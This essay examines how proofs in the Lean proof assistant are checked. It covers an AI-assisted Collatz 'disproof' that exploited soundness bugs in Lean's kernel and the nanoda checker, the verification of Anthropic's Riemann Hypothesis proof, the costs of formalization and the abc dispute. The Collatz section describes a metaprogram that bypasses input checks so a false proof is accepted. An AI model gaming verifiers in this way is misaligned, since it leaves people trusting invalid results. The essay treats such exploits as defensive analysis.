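On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the conjecture, produced with help from AI and containing no `sorry`. A week-old version of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it too. The Lean developers traced the failure to two unrelated faults, and the forum user skybrian quotes their account at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

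Lean lets users define new types of object, and its kernel mishandled some definitions that use another type inside them. The kernel processes such a definition by building a simplified copy, which can omit a detail if the objects themselves do not depend on it. Because the kernel checked only the copy, someone could put a meaningless expression in the omitted part and use it to prove a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including that the Collatz conjecture is false. Lean's ordinary input checks would have caught the expression, so the disproof used a metaprogram to send the definition straight to the kernel.

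Nanoda did check the part of the disproof that Lean's kernel skipped. But when an expression picks out one component of a larger object, that version of nanoda did not verify the object's type. The skipped part contained an expression of this kind with the wrong type.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. An hour later, the developers posted a correction that makes the kernel check the arguments it had been skipping. Jeremy Chen had already reported the fault in nanoda, which was corrected a week before Gopinathan's report about Lean. Current versions of both programs reject the disproof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

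The developers concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the disproof needed a different fault in each of two programs. That is reasonable if the concern is an honest mistake, which is unlikely to fit both faults by chance. It is less reassuring when a person or AI system is searching for a way to get an invalid proof accepted, because one proof can exploit different faults in the two programs. The checker lean4lean did not help either, because its handling of these definitions was translated from the official kernel and had the same bug. A recipient should therefore ask how a checker was written before counting it as independent.

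Lean's developers acknowledged in their release note of 28 July that comparator would not have stopped the disproof, because this fault survived the export. Six days earlier, they had corrected a less serious soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release note for that correction, a malicious metaprogram could exploit the bug only while running in the same process as the kernel, so comparator users were safe.

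The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, promised to invest in more testing and more independent checkers. On its *Lean Kernel Arena* page, it runs many checkers on a shared set of tests and invites new tests, especially proofs that a checker should reject.

### A proof in 175,187 files

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. He posted a four-page statement and a Lean library of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, but no proof that a person could read. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported that Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense". The newspaper said that reviewing the files would probably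 take weeks.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. They could move quickly because they did not have to understand it, and because Alpöge had proved a statement that was already in Mathlib. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe the project that produced this statement. They had also used the underlying theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been hard if their definitions were badly wrong.

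For the second check, dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof. For the third, the community wrote a file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a second tool, con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published more detailed records of their checks. Rubinstein (2026) presents his in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The figures for Sutherland's check come from Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* and ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

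| Check | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile every file | Rubinstein and Sutherland | All 175,187 compiled without errors |
| List the axioms | Rubinstein and Sutherland | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Rebuild on an isolated machine with no network | Sutherland | The exported proof, more than 61.5 billion bytes, was identical |
| Replay each file through Lean's kernel | Rubinstein and Sutherland | Accepted all 175,187 |
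| nanoda | Rubinstein and Sutherland | Accepted; Sutherland's run took 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche | Sutherland | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| lean4lean | Sutherland | Accepted, after he raised a limit on the number of steps and reran five files |

Compiling the library took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. The independent checkers were faster because they only read the finished proof, whereas compiling has to run all the tactics that construct it. Nanoda also ran on 80 threads at once. In Rubinstein's run, it checked the 1,484,729 definitions, lemmas and other declarations on which the main theorems depend.

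The five main theorems cover the Riemann Hypothesis and a generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, which resemble the zeta function but multiply its terms by a repeating pattern of numbers. As unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out, this version is narrower than some other conjectures also called the generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The communities' certificate covers only the ordinary Riemann Hypothesis. For the other theorems, Rubinstein prints the Lean statements and explains why they express the intended claims. Sutherland tested the meaning by checking whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis.

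The most interesting evidence for the fourth check comes from con-leche and a related program, con-ron. Each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. This is the third of the defences in *Lean4Lean*. Independent checkers cannot provide it, because if Lean's logic had a flaw, every program that implemented the logic correctly would accept the same false proofs. Users of con-leche must still trust the compiler and the hardware it runs on.

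Several other people ran checkers in other languages, including one in C# and one in Java. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all these programs have unnoticed bugs. Those bugs would also have to let the same wrong proof through. Two programs, one of them out of date, accepted the Collatz disproof. Getting a wrong proof past current versions of half a dozen, two of which have been proved correct, would be much harder. Xataka reports that Sutherland put the chance of something being amiss at approximately zero. This estimate is still an impression, like the Kepler referees' 99%, but the referees checked only a sample of their proof, while the checkers went through every step of this one.

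### Which checks were independent of Anthropic

Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and the release came a day after the company's stock market debut. Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, called the timing "horrible" and rejected a cynical reading of it. He said that he and Claude had checked the argument in Lean, but outsiders had good reason to want checks that did not depend on Anthropic.

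The formal statement is clearly independent, since Loeffler and Stoll had described it in print the year before. The builds by members of the Lean community and the runs by Sutherland at MIT are also independent in the most important sense, because people outside the project used their own computers to run checkers that the project had not written. Both checkers, Nanoda and Lean's kernel, existed before the proof.

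Rubinstein ran his check on Waterloo's servers, but he used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to do it. Only the kernels determined whether the proof was accepted, but Claude Code could in principle have run the wrong command or misreported a result. Rubinstein published his scripts and a dated log so that anyone could repeat the work without Claude, and Sutherland's results agree with his.

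The Lean FRO, a non-profit, endorsed the communities' statement. Its chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, works at Amazon Web Services, as its *About* page discloses, and Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic. This connection matters little here because the case for the proof doesn't rest on the Lean FRO's word. The proof and the checkers are public, and dozens of people with no such connection got the same result.

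### A shorter proof, and what has turned up since

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in two editions. One has about 300,000 lines and is written to be readable. The other has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original. This shorter edition compiles in one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer if Mathlib is already installed, which means many more people can check it.

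Outsiders had already tried to trim the original by deleting code that the final theorems did not use, but they could remove only about 8%, and the result never compiled. Sernau told other developers that he had expanded the definitions into one long, flat argument, looked for simplifications across the old file boundaries, and repackaged the result. Some parts needed completely new arguments. The short version is therefore some evidence against a trick hidden in the original, since the trick would have had to survive the rewriting. The evidence would be stronger if a different AI system or a human team had done the work.

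Rubinstein finished checking the compact edition on 26 November. All 794 files compiled, the theorems used only the three standard axioms, and comparator confirmed that the five statements matched the challenge file. This time he ran comparator in its strictest mode, with six kernels, which took five hours. He ran it without its sandbox, which his cluster does not allow, but Sutherland got the same result on two machines with the sandbox on.

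The only embarrassment so far came from a remark by Alpöge, not from the Lean code. He had said he released only code because a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the figure. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* reports that on 23 November he admitted this was a joke and apologized. He also acknowledged that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material. A proof checker verifies only the formal proof, so an author's remarks about it need the same scepticism as any other claim.

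Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that by 1 December people had raised minor technical points and quibbled about terminology, but nobody had documented a serious error. Computer tests had also confirmed some of the proof's concrete consequences for the distribution of primes. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers awarding the prize.

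A proof's axioms need checking even when its code compiles, as an extension of the proof shows. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had adapted the method to a broader family of zeta functions. An independent check the next day found that the code built correctly and used exactly three outside axioms, all of which Axiom Math had declared. These stand in for published theorems that nobody has yet formalized in the project. This is legitimate, but the result holds only if each axiom matches the theorem it replaces. Someone still has to compare them by hand, as Flyspeck's team did with the tame graphs.

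## What formalization costs

Checking a finished formal proof is quick. One independent checker took under half an hour to check the whole Riemann Hypothesis proof. Writing a formal proof takes far more resources, and the total is hard to express as a single figure because people's labour, calendar time, computing, and libraries that other people wrote earlier don't convert neatly into one another.

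### Twenty work years for Flyspeck

Hales estimates that Flyspeck took 20 work years and produced about half a million lines of proof scripts. It ran for 11 years and 7 months, from January 2003 to August 2014. That averages to fewer than two people working full-time, although the official account has 22 authors.

Accounts of Hales's original forecast also give the number 20, but some give it as 20 years and others as 20 work years. The project finished more than eight years early if he meant calendar years, but the forecast was almost exactly right if he meant work years. Work years seems more likely, since Hales uses that unit for the finished project. But his retrospective doesn't mention a forecast, and he calls the final figure an estimate, so the match may only mean that nobody revised the first guess.

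If a work year costs $100,000, including overheads, Flyspeck's 20 work years of labour cost $2 million. At $50,000 a year the total would be $1 million, and at $150,000 it would be $3 million. The true figure depends on how much of the work was done by doctoral students and by the group in Hanoi, whose pay was presumably lower.

Some of this money paid for Hales's revision of the mathematics rather than for formalization in the narrow sense. Much of the time spent on proof scripts went to searching for theorems, because HOL Light users generally have to cite each one by name. Hales recorded about ten thousand of his own searches.

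The computing was cheap by comparison. Checking the nonlinear inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours, or about $250 at an assumed five cents an hour. The main part of the proof runs on a laptop in about five hours, and the other two computational parts take less than a day each.

The computing bill matters little, as one unfinished job shows. The team had checked the classification of tame graphs only in Isabelle. According to Hales, Solovyev's experiments suggest that HOL Light could verify it in about 3,000 hours, which would cost $150 at the same assumed price. Nobody had finished this as of 2022. The remaining work included checking that two people's translations of the definitions agreed.

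The work on libraries is the hardest part to estimate. Hales and colleagues say that HOL Light's standard library grew largely under the project's influence, but Hales does not say whether the 20 work years include Harrison's work on the library.

### Nineteen months for the Liquid Tensor Experiment

The Liquid Tensor Experiment ran from December 2020 to July 2022. The Lean community's completion announcement lists 18 people who formalized the proof and six others who gave technical help, but does not estimate their hours. A German research fellowship paid for Commelin's time, a Microsoft grant paid for part of Buzzard's, and Carnegie Mellon University provided server support.

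These facts allow only a very rough range for the total work. It would be 1.6 work years if Commelin had worked full time and everyone else had contributed nothing, and 28.5 if all 18 had worked full time throughout. The real figure must be well inside that range, so multiplying 19 months by one salary would not give the labour cost. The range also excludes the years of volunteer work that had already gone into Mathlib.

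### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude produced the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995. Using an AI system to write a formal proof is called autoformalization. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents worked for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. They proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses about 29,500 of them.

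Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics during the run and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally suggested priorities or offered encouragement. The agents were poor at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the proof of a theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening. They had expected another step to take weeks, and it took 2 hours and 16 minutes.

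Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of what they had done and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory that helped build the Prove2Me platform, adds that the agents duplicated one another's work. Anthropic says the effort succeeded after it switched to Prove2Me.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that divides a proof among agents by storing each theorem's statement separately from its proof. An agent can prove one theorem by assuming others that nobody has proved yet, and these become tasks for other agents. Once those are all proved, the platform marks the first theorem as proved. Nobody can edit a statement after posting it, so the proofs that rely on it remain valid.

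This resembles a blueprint with `sorry` placeholders, but it avoids the recompiling that becomes a bottleneck when many agents make changes at once. In an ordinary Lean project, changing one file forces Lean to recompile every file that depends on it, even if only a proof has changed. Prove2Me also keeps a description of each theorem in ordinary language, so agents can search for a result before proving it again.

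It is less clear how much the platform contributed to the success. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calls the platform the only variable that changed between failure and success. Anthropic does not claim to have held everything else fixed, and Tianyi Peng, the researcher who led the run, is also one of the platform's creators. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the platform's effect from that of newer models in their own case studies.

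The run also benefited from a lot of earlier work. Claude followed a 1995 exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, which simplifies Wiles's argument. It built on Mathlib and took its opening steps from the published plan of Buzzard's project at Imperial College London. It also adapted 106 files from that project and from flt-regular, an earlier formal proof of the theorem for certain exponents.

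### Pricing the Fermat run

Anthropic says the run used about six billion output tokens, the pieces of text by which AI companies charge for what a model writes. The model was internal and roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The Next Web gives Fable 5.1's list price as $50 per million output tokens, so the output would cost about $300,000 (6,000 × $50). Simon Willison, who blogs about AI software, lists the newer Fable 5.2 at $40, which would reduce the cost to about $240,000.

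Neither figure is what the project cost. Anthropic didn't pay list price for its own model, and list prices presumably include a margin. On the other hand, several costs are missing:

- Input tokens, the text that the agents read. If they read ten tokens for every one they wrote, that would be 60 billion tokens, or $480,000 at Fable 5.2's list price of $8 per million. Discounts for text that a model reads repeatedly would reduce this.
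- The failed attempts. The six billion tokens appear to cover only the successful run, yet the earlier attempts supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, leaving out boilerplate (standard code that a program generates).
- Staff time. Five people working for two months would add 10 months of labour, and somebody also had to build Prove2Me.
- Training the model, which Anthropic would have done anyway.

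The three large projects compare as follows:

| | Flyspeck | Liquid Tensor Experiment | Fermat's Last Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | About 20 work years | 18 named formalizers, hours not stated | Small team, hours not stated |
| Calendar time | 11 years 7 months | 19 months | 11 days, without the failed attempts |
| Computing | About 5,000 processor-hours for the inequalities | No large computation | About 6 billion output tokens, plus input |
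| Earlier work | HOL Light's libraries, partly written for Flyspeck | Mathlib | Mathlib, and 106 files adapted from two other projects |

The calendar time needed for formalization has fallen enormously, and the fall is well documented. The cost has probably fallen a lot too, but comparing $2 million with $300,000 makes the size of the drop seem more certain than it is. The $2 million figure rests on an assumed salary and includes years of mathematical revision, while the $300,000 figure covers only the text that the agents produced.

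### What the Fermat proof did not do

Kevin Buzzard had been leading a project to formalize the same theorem since 2024. In *FLT*, a post on his Xena blog, he congratulated Anthropic and noted that the theorem was the last one left to formalize on Freek Wiedijk's list of 100, a benchmark that had lasted 20 years.

He did not think mathematicians learned much about the theorem from it. A Hacker News thread started by jlebar (2026) quotes him as saying that he was already 99.9% sure of Wiles's proof, and that most number theorists were 100% sure. This makes the run hard to justify as a way of settling doubt. With a 0.1% chance of an error and a cost of $300,000, an undetected error would have to cause $300 million in harm for the expected saving to cover the cost.

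Buzzard was much more impressed by what the run showed about formalization. He told Anthropic that it was a big step towards automatically formalizing the modern mathematical literature, which could uncover errors, reduce the load on referees and make it possible to check AI-written mathematics rigorously. He also saw from this proof, which has many layers, that AI-written proofs had become reliable enough to build on.

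Buzzard's own project was different. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, he explains that he had proposed only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, by a more modern route than the one Claude followed. He compares this to formalizing the papers by Wiles and Taylor, about 150 pages, without their references. Claude went much further in that respect, but Buzzard had also promised to add basic objects from number theory to Mathlib and to write an interactive document in which people could explore the modern proof.

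He received £1 million for five years of this work and wondered whether Anthropic had spent more in 11 days. Nobody outside the company knows, and even equal sums would have paid for different things.

### Smaller bills, and why cost per line misleads

Some smaller projects have published what they paid for AI models. *Clawristotle* is a repository with two formal proofs that AI agents wrote in 2026 under human direction. One concerns the steady states of a plasma. It is 10,445 lines long and took 10 days and about $6,300. The other proves Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a textbook result that certain algebraic measurements of an n-dimensional space are zero above level n. It is 5,061 lines long and took 35 days and about $15,000. The dollar amounts do not include the time of the people who chose the theorems, fixed the definitions and checked the final statements.

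Chen and colleagues list four projects that contributors completed on Prove2Me with ordinary monthly subscriptions, which they price at about $200 per person. The largest formalized material from a textbook on bandit algorithms (methods for choosing between options with uncertain rewards) and produced 151,000 lines for $400. They compare it with an earlier project in which a swarm of agents formalized a combinatorics textbook in 130,000 lines, for an estimated $100,000 in metered charges.

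Dividing each of these bills by the number of lines gives a very wide range:

| Project | Cost counted | Lines | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flyspeck | $2 million, labour at an assumed salary | 500,000 | $4.00 |
| Grothendieck's vanishing theorem | $15,000, model charges | 5,061 | $2.96 |
| Combinatorics textbook | $100,000, metered charges | 130,000 | $0.77 |
| Plasma steady states | $6,300, model charges | 10,445 | $0.60 |
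| Fermat's Last Theorem | $300,000, output tokens at list price | 13 million | $0.02 |
| Bandit algorithms textbook | $400, subscriptions | 151,000 | $0.003 |

The top figure is more than a thousand times the bottom one, but the ratio is a poor measure of efficiency, partly because the projects were billed differently. A subscriber pays the same flat fee however much of the allowance an agent uses, so the $400 the contributors paid may not match what the computing cost. Chen and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with the metered charges.

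The number of lines is also a poor measure of what a project achieved. Two weeks after the Fermat run, Anthropic's staff asked Claude to compare the result with human-written Lean. Claude reported that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files were verbatim copies of material elsewhere, and that one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. Deleting the copies would improve the proof but raise its cost per line. The effect was larger when Anthropic cut its Riemann Hypothesis proof from 17 million lines to 76,000, which made the original bill over 200 times as high per line.

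Cost per line is hard to interpret even across the *Clawristotle* projects, which used similar tools and billing. The vanishing theorem cost nearly five times as much per line as the plasma result, but that could reflect a harder theorem, missing library material or more work tidying the code. Someone planning a formalization would learn more from the price of a completed project that formalized a theorem of similar difficulty and started from a similar library.

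Anthropic researchers using three personal subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. At $200 a month each, the subscriptions cost $600, or about $60 for the three days alone. This suggests that formalizing a substantial known theorem can now cost less than a conference trip, if there is a good written proof and somebody has time to supervise.

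### The work left for people

The effort needed to agree on a statement depends mainly on how much the statement relies on, not on the length of the proof. Agreeing on the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem took almost no effort because it fits on one line and was already in Mathlib. A recent research result may depend on many new definitions. On Prove2Me, the person who proposes a project has an AI agent draft the main theorem, its definitions and the most important intermediate results. That person must then confirm each statement individually, and a moderator reviews the project before it opens.

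Auditing is necessary because AI systems often formalize the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which only about 43% of the statements that had formal proofs were faithful to the originals. To help people who can't read Lean, Prove2Me has a second agent, which has not seen the source, translate the code literally into ordinary mathematics. A person then compares the translation with the original. For one number theory problem, the second agent pointed out that the formal statement allowed two sets to be chosen independently and either of them to be empty. The translation makes an audit quicker, but the auditor has to trust it and would not notice a mistranslation that happened to match the source.

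False intermediate statements are less dangerous, since the kernel will not accept a proof of them, but they waste work. On the last day of the Fermat run, one agent approved a lemma that was false as written. Before anyone tried to prove it, another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about.

A formal proof needs maintenance for as long as people want to use it with current software. When Anthropic moved the Fermat proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, 7,620 of its 29,511 proof files changed and 5,672 needed individual repair. If each repair took a person 10 minutes, that single update would take about 945 hours, or roughly half a work year. AI agents can presumably do most of this work, but running them costs money. Each full build also occupies 96 processor cores for 5 hours and 52 minutes, or about 563 core-hours.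 Flyspeck had the same problem on a smaller scale when Harrison changed how his library handled limits and the old proof scripts had to be updated to match.

Moving the useful parts into Mathlib would spread this burden, but Mathlib could not accept the proof as it stands. Claude's assessment lists more than 900 files over the library's length limit and theorems proved only in restricted form where Mathlib would want the general version. People also have to review every contribution. Buzzard, who helps maintain Mathlib, says the library does not currently accept AI reviews and its reviewers are reluctant to take on AI-written code because so much of it is poor. The Next Web reports about 3,000 proposed changes were already open, with more than 600 active in the review queue.

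The remaining expense is explaining the mathematics. Anthropic removed the agents' comments from the published code because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, though it also released a written walk-through. Buzzard had promised a document in which readers could explore the modern proof, and he doubted that Anthropic would produce anything like it. His grant runs until September 2029 and is still paying for that document, among other work.

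## Disputes that formalization has not settled

The effort needed to formalize a proof has fallen so much that it no longer explains why some disputes stay open. Nobody has yet formalized the disputed step in Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture in a way that convinces the doubters. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof with a Lean version, but people still argue about which question the proof answers and who deserves the credit.

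### The abc conjecture and Corollary 3.12

The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. It says that c is rarely much larger than the product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 27 = 32, those primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, slightly less than c. More exactly, for any fixed power greater than 1, only finitely many triples have a c larger than the product raised to that power.

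Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, posted his proof on his website in 2012. It is about 600 pages long and uses a theory he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. Workshops in 2015 and 2016 did not spread understanding of it, according to *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020). Mochizuki is the editor in chief of the journal that accepted the proof, though the other editors said he took no part in the decision.

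The dispute is about Corollary 3.12 in the third of the four papers, an inequality from which Mochizuki derives the abc conjecture. He says the corollary follows from Theorem 3.11, but his critics can't see how.

Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, gives a simplified picture of the strategy. Raising numbers to the power N preserves multiplication, since (xy)ᴺ = xᴺyᴺ, but not addition. For example, (1 + 1)² is 4, while 1² + 1² is 2. He glues together two copies of a number system so that x in one corresponds to xᴺ in the other. This gluing preserves multiplication but not addition.

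A number's size can be measured by its logarithm, h, which Mochizuki calls its height. The gluing turns h into Nh. Mochizuki says that IUT can describe both copies inside one common container with a small error E, and that the two heights are nearly equal. Then Nh ≤ h + E, so h ≤ E/(N − 1). If N is 10 and E is 18, for example, h is at most 2. In the real argument, h is the height of an elliptic curve, a kind of curve that number theorists can associate with the triple a, b, c, and a suitable bound on h gives the abc conjecture.

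This works only if h and Nh are measured on the same scale. A table 2 metres long is also 200 centimetres long, which matches 2 with 200 but puts no limit on the table's length.

### The objection and the reply

Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto in 2018 to discuss the proof with Mochizuki. Afterwards they wrote that they had come "to the conclusion that there is no proof", as quoted by Lenz, a claim-checking site. They had simplified the theory by treating copies of the same object as one object, although Mochizuki labels the copies as different. They then followed the scales around a diagram of the comparisons he makes and returned to the start with a different scale. Allowing an extra factor of about ℓ², where ℓ is a prime number used in the construction, repairs the diagram, but in the simplified picture above it makes E so large that the bound is useless.

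Mochizuki (2025), in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, replies that Scholze and Stix refuted a theory of their own. In his view, they merged copies that his argument must keep distinct, and they never proved that a flaw in the simplified version implies a flaw in the original. He says their manuscript only expresses confidence that restoring the details would make no difference. He compares this to disproving x² · y² = z² and announcing that Pythagoras was wrong. He adds that they have neither published the manuscript in a journal nor accepted his offers of further discussion.

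This demand is fair, because anyone who refutes a simplified argument should show that the simplification kept everything that mattered. But Scholze and Stix can reasonably answer that an author has to prove his own theorem. Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, a post on his mathematics and physics blog, notes that they asked Mochizuki for the argument at this step and left without a convincing one. They did not claim to have shown that nobody could supply it.

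Scholze later went further, writing in a 2020 comment that "there is just no way that anything like what Mochizuki does can work". A reader quotes the comment under Woit's *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*. In the same discussion, James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length and came to share the critics' concerns, compares the labels to putting the two sides of a faulty line of code on separate computers so that neither reports an error. Mochizuki wrote his 2025 report largely to rebut Boyd.

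The evidence that Mochizuki has not explained the step is much stronger than the evidence that nobody could explain it. The mathematician Kirti Joshi holds a third position. In *Construction of Arithmetic Teichmuller Spaces III* (2024), he argues that the proof appears incomplete because it needs several genuinely different versions of a certain structure and does not show that they exist. He says that his own work supplies them and that Scholze and Stix were also wrong. According to Woit, both Mochizuki and Scholze reject Joshi's version.

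### Who could write the formal version

The abc conjecture is easy to state in Lean. Timothy Chow points out in a comment on *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* that a complete Lean proof would settle the main controversy at once, without anyone having to agree about labels or copies. A reader would need to check only the definitions in the final statement, which involve little more than whole numbers and primes.

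Getting that far by Mochizuki's route requires formalizing the disputed step, including definitions of the objects in it. Both sides would have to accept the definitions before a partial result could change anyone's mind. If the definitions merge objects that Mochizuki keeps apart, he can say that the code describes a different theory. If they keep the objects apart but assume a relation between them as strong as the conclusion, his critics can say that the code assumes what it was supposed to prove.

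Hales had a much easier task in this respect, because he wanted a formal proof, understood the argument, and could replace any part he disliked. Rebuilding the proof around Marchal's cells did not change the meaning of the conjecture, so the formal proof still settled it. Outsiders who formalize IUT have less freedom, since Mochizuki has already dismissed reworkings of the theory as "fabricated" versions logically unrelated to his own.

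A failed attempt to formalize Mochizuki's proof would not settle much either. Chow notes that Mochizuki could always blame the formalizers or Lean itself. The only result from a proof assistant that could refute that excuse is a formal disproof of the abc conjecture, which Chow doubts anyone expects.

Another of Chow's objections, that he saw no sign anyone on Mochizuki's side considered formalization worthwhile, no longer holds. In his October 2025 report, Mochizuki called Lean the "best and perhaps the only technology available" for freeing mathematical truth from social and political pressures. A workshop in Tokyo that July had convinced him that there was no fundamental obstacle to formalizing IUT. He still expected it to take at least several more years, and he warned that people can misread what a piece of Lean code verifies. He thought the main difficulty was that no mathematician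 had both a thorough understanding of IUT and professional expertise in Lean.

To show how slow such work can be, he mentioned that nobody had yet finished formalizing Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude finished a formalization less than a year later, in 11 days, and TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* says the result is more than five times the size of Mathlib. Missing libraries are also a smaller problem now. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that AI agents have formalized a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra, geometry and number theory. But Claude had a clear exposition of the Fermat proof to follow, and Mochizuki's readers complain that none exists for the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12.

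In April 2026 Mochizuki set out a five-stage plan that starts with the disputed step, then covers the proof of Theorem 3.11, the first two papers, the earlier results they rely on, and finally the numerical estimates. He thought his own group would most likely have to write the code for the first two stages, but that groups less closely connected to his could do much of the rest, perhaps with autoformalization. His group was still early in the first stage. It had written what he calls skeletal Lean code for the end of the disputed derivation, from a statement he labels "3.11.5" to Corollary 3.12. He said this code recorded the logic "in a nonnegatable fashion", but he did not release it because it needed more detail. He sees Lean mainly as a way to communicate the argument, since he considers the logic simple and has no doubt that it is correct.

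Statement 3.11.5 does not appear in the original papers. Mochizuki obtained it by moving one operation from the derivation of Corollary 3.12 into the statement before it. He is free to reorganize his proof, but a skeleton shows only that the conclusion follows from whatever the code assumes. Flyspeck's main HOL Light theorem also assumed the list of tame graphs, but a separate Isabelle proof established it. If 3.11.5 already contains the comparison that the critics question, the last part of the derivation is easy and the difficulty lies in deriving 3.11.5. Mochizuki reported substantial progress on code for that earlier part. Outsiders can't judge how much the skeleton assumes until he releases it.

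### Project LANA

A group with members from both communities has also been working on the problem. ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA for Computer-Assisted Verification* (2026) made the project public on 31 March, after preparations that began in autumn 2023. LANA stands for "Lean for ANAbelian geometry". Anabelian geometry, on which IUT draws, studies how far certain groups of symmetries determine a geometric object. The project is building a Lean library for this field and examining IUT.

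Its leader, Fumiharu Kato, got the idea from the Liquid Tensor Experiment and recruited that project's leaders, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz. The other core members are Kiran Kedlaya of the University of California, San Diego, and Yuichiro Hoshi of Mochizuki's institute in Kyoto. People had already asked Commelin whether Lean should be used to verify IUT. In ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), he recalls answering yes, but only if experts in the theory took part.

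The members spent more than a year trying to understand the argument, at meetings in Japan, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States. Hoshi's job was to explain IUT to the others, especially how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. In March he wrote, with regret, that many of them still felt "some insurmountable wall there". Topaz, who works in both anabelian geometry and Lean, said they could now state the difficult point precisely enough to formalize it, but could not resolve it.

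This counts against the proof more than another hostile review would have, because Hoshi knows the theory well and his listeners wanted to understand it. Before joining, Kedlaya had even concluded that the inconsistency Scholze and Stix seemed to have found came from a miscommunication. He promised to use his standing among number theorists to promote IUT if the project reached a positive conclusion.

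The project published its interim report on 17 July. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) summarizes two points that the original papers leave unclear. Both concern the "q-pilot", which roughly corresponds to x in the simplified picture, while the "Θ-pilot" corresponds to xᴺ:

- Mochizuki calculates the size of the q-pilot in two ways and treats the calculations as "tautologically equivalent". The papers do not clearly explain why they are.
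- His algorithm has several possible outputs. The papers do not clearly explain how one of these can be identified with the data that the input determines.

The members also examined Scholze and Stix's objection, in passages that Wolfgang Keller quotes in a comment under Woit's *Various and Sundry*. The members agree that the scales in the diagram do not match, and that forcing them to match would ruin the inequality. But as they understand the proof, Mochizuki compares quantities within one copy, not across the link between two copies, so the mismatch "does not, by itself, establish a defect in the intended proof strategy". In their reconstruction, the inequality depends on a compatibility condition, numbered (9-1), which they call "not manifestly false" but have not proved.

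Woit, who says he is not an expert, thinks that the report confirms a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix said there was one, and that the journal's refereeing failed. Keller objects that LANA's members give a different reason for the difficulty. The members suspend judgment because they can't tell whether they have found a gap or failed to understand something.

Woit's view of the published papers is hard to dispute. A proof is meant to convince trained readers, and this one did not convince a willing team, even with one of the theory's experts available to help. Whether condition (9-1) is true is a separate question, and Mochizuki's position on it is stronger after the report than it was after the 2018 objection. The report also gives everyone something much smaller to check than 600 pages.

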